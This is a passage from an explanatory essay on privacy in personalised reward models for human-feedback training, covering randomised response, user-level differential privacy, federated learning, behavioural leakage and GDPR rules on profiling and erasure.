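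To keep the resident's total at 1, each of the ten answers can use only 0.1. The tablet then gives the true answer 52.5% of the time, and the factor of 4.7 rises to about 400. A manufacturer that would have needed 1,000 true answers to estimate the split between paths now needs about 400,000 answers from tablets.

Accuracy suffers more with a personal reward, because all the answers must come from one person. Ten answers at level 0.1 are together worth 10/400, or 0.025, of an honest answer, while a single answer at level 1 is worth 0.21. Asking more questions therefore makes the estimate less accurate, because the tablet has to flip more of the answers with each extra question.

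### A limit for the whole user

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that reward models have a general version of this problem. With randomised response, their bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of answers per user. Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, collects the true answers and adds noise during training.

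At each step, the program calculates the average change each user's answers would make to the reward model. If most users' averages are close together, no single user can move the overall average far, so a little noise is enough to hide any one user's contribution. The averages should be closer together when each user gives more answers. With 50 answers per user at a privacy level of 3, the program needed noise of 0.46, compared with 1.18 for an earlier method that also protects each user's full set of answers.

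The guarantee covers all of one user's choices. It treats the messages and replies as public, so it wouldn't protect the engineer's question about medication.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the same small model before preference training. The privately trained model won 39% of the time at level 3, so the training had made it worse, and 63% at level 8. The results were therefore useful only at a level where the privacy guarantee is weak. In the worst case, it allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of nearly 3,000, though a real observer would probably learn much less.

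To keep the averages close together, the method also drops any user who is near fewer than half of the others in the current batch. This is a drawback for personalisation, because the dropped users may be the people with unusual tastes, whose answers are most needed to learn the shared part of a personal reward. The test probably couldn't reveal this problem, because far fewer than 1,800 people judged the Reddit summaries, so the "users" were presumably artificial groups of comparisons.

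### Making only the reward private

Cho and Sun add noise only while fitting the reward model. Under differential privacy, no one can weaken a private result's guarantee by processing it further, as long as they don't go back to the original data. This property is called *post-processing*. A company can therefore use the private reward to choose between a chatbot's replies without adding more noise. Methods that also train the chatbot on the private data have to divide either the data or the privacy level between the two stages.

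This guarantee covers a whole record, including the message, both replies and the choice, but only one record at a time. At a level of 0.5 per record, someone who contributes ten records has a total level of 5, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 150.

Cho and Sun fitted a simple reward to 32,000 comparisons of chatbot replies and tested it on 8,000 more.

| Privacy level per record | Accuracy of the private reward | Accuracy of two rival private methods |
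|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 51.9% and 53.0% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 51.9% and 52.9% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 52.0% and 52.8% |

The rival methods train a chatbot rather than just a reward, so the researchers had to score them differently, by which reply the chatbot assigned a higher probability. All these methods are private, so the table can't show how much accuracy is lost to privacy. Weakening the protection fourfold raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that noise wasn't the main limit. Cho and Sun think the limit was the reward's fixed set of features.

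In their theory, ten times as much data cuts the ordinary error tenfold and the extra error from privacy a hundredfold. Privacy therefore adds little error to a shared model with thousands of records but much more to a reward fitted to a handful.

### Why a personal reward can't hide its own user

Both methods protect the people whose answers train a shared reward. Giving the user of a personal reward the same guarantee would be contradictory, because the reward is supposed to depend on that person's answers.

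Suppose half the residents have b = 0.1 and half have b = 0.3, and a guarantee at level 1 covers each resident's answers and everything that follows from them, including the arm's path. The chance that the arm takes path B can be at most 2.7 times as high for one kind of resident as for the other. If the arm is right equally often for both kinds, it takes the right path at most 73% of the time. With a shared reward it does so 50% of the time, so personalisation still helps, but more than a quarter of residents get the wrong path. At level 3, the 73% limit rises to 95%.

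*EpiPersona* (2026), which presents a personal preference model, suggests differential privacy for user vectors as future work. This limit would apply to any such method, unless its privacy guarantee excludes whatever only the user sees.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds noise at a different point, when a system scores several replies and picks the best. The noise limits what each reply reveals about the reward model's training data. It also makes the choice less sensitive to small differences in score, which reduces over-optimisation. In the paper's analysis, noise below a certain amount does not worsen performance, because avoiding over-optimisation already requires that much caution. In its example, this holds for any privacy level above about 0.8, where a higher level means less noise.

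The example assumes that one person's data can change a score by at most 0.1, which is plausible for a reward trained on thousands of people. But in a personal reward, the user's own answers might change a score by a whole point, and the free level would then start at about 8. Every reply also uses up more of the total, so a long conversation weakens the guarantee.

### Keeping the data on the user's device

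The provider sees every true answer with both AUP-RLHF and Cho and Sun's method. Both methods protect users from outsiders who examine the finished model, but not from the provider's staff or a thief who copies its database. Randomised response on the user's device protects against all three.

Another approach is *federated learning*, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them into a new shared model. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to human feedback. With ten users of a film recommender, accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. On generating film reviews, the federated system matched or beat one that pooled all the data, though that comparison used five simulated clients and a single run. The feedback was simulated in both tests. *FedRLHF* offers no formal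 privacy guarantee, because the changes a device sends can themselves carry information. Fan and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy where users need a guarantee.

Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, tested personal reward models with 34 real annotators and 40 simulated users. The devices first trained one shared model together, and then each tuned it on its own data. The resulting personal rewards were more accurate than those that started from a model trained on pooled data. Kim attributes the difference to pooling, which mixes contradictory preferences in every training step, whereas a device learns one person's preferences before the server averages anything. Protecting privacy may therefore not reduce accuracy here. But the real annotators had given about 4,250 comparisons each on average, far more than most users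 would.

A user who has given ten answers could download the shared part of a reward model and fit the vector locally, which takes little computing power. The cup-carrying arm could keep b in its own memory and never send it anywhere. This is harder for a chatbot that runs in a data centre, because either the user's device sends the vector to the provider, or the provider sends several replies for the device to choose from. In the second case, the provider may still learn the choice from what the user writes next.

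Some of the information is revealed by the personalised behaviour itself. A visitor who sees the arm keep well away from one resident's face and pass close to another's can guess which resident is nervous. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, call this behavioural leakage. They also describe an assistant that looks up medical information to recommend a restaurant, and one that mentions a private appointment when asked about the morning's plans. A differentially private model doesn't prevent any of this, because the information enters through the user's profile or calendar after training. They therefore want privacy audits to follow a system over many interactions and to check which data it retrieves as well as what it tells the user.

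Companies can also store less about each user and limit how long personal signals last, as Cai and colleagues suggest. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn the shared part of a personal reward without knowing which rater gave which answer, information that Barreto and colleagues' method needed. It reports competitive results on simulated control tasks. But a new user still has to answer questions, and the system still fits a reward to those answers.

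### Profiling and erasure in European law

Fan and colleagues warn that collecting patients' feedback in one place could violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation, as adopted in 2016, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, personal preferences, behaviour or movements. A user vector linked to an account fits this definition closely. Health data has extra protection, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it.

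People can also ask a company to erase their personal data, for instance after withdrawing consent, although the right has exceptions. A company that stores each user's answers and vector separately can delete them easily. Removing a user's influence from the shared part of the model is harder because its weights reflect everyone's answers. The regulation's text doesn't mention reward models or settle whether a company would have to retrain one after a deletion.

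A privacy guarantee covering all of a person's answers would strengthen the case against retraining. At level 1, apart from the small allowance δ, a company is at most 2.7 times as likely to end up with its shared model using that person's real answers as it would be using any others they might have given. The case is much weaker at level 8. But a company that collected answers anonymously can't find one person's answers to delete them.
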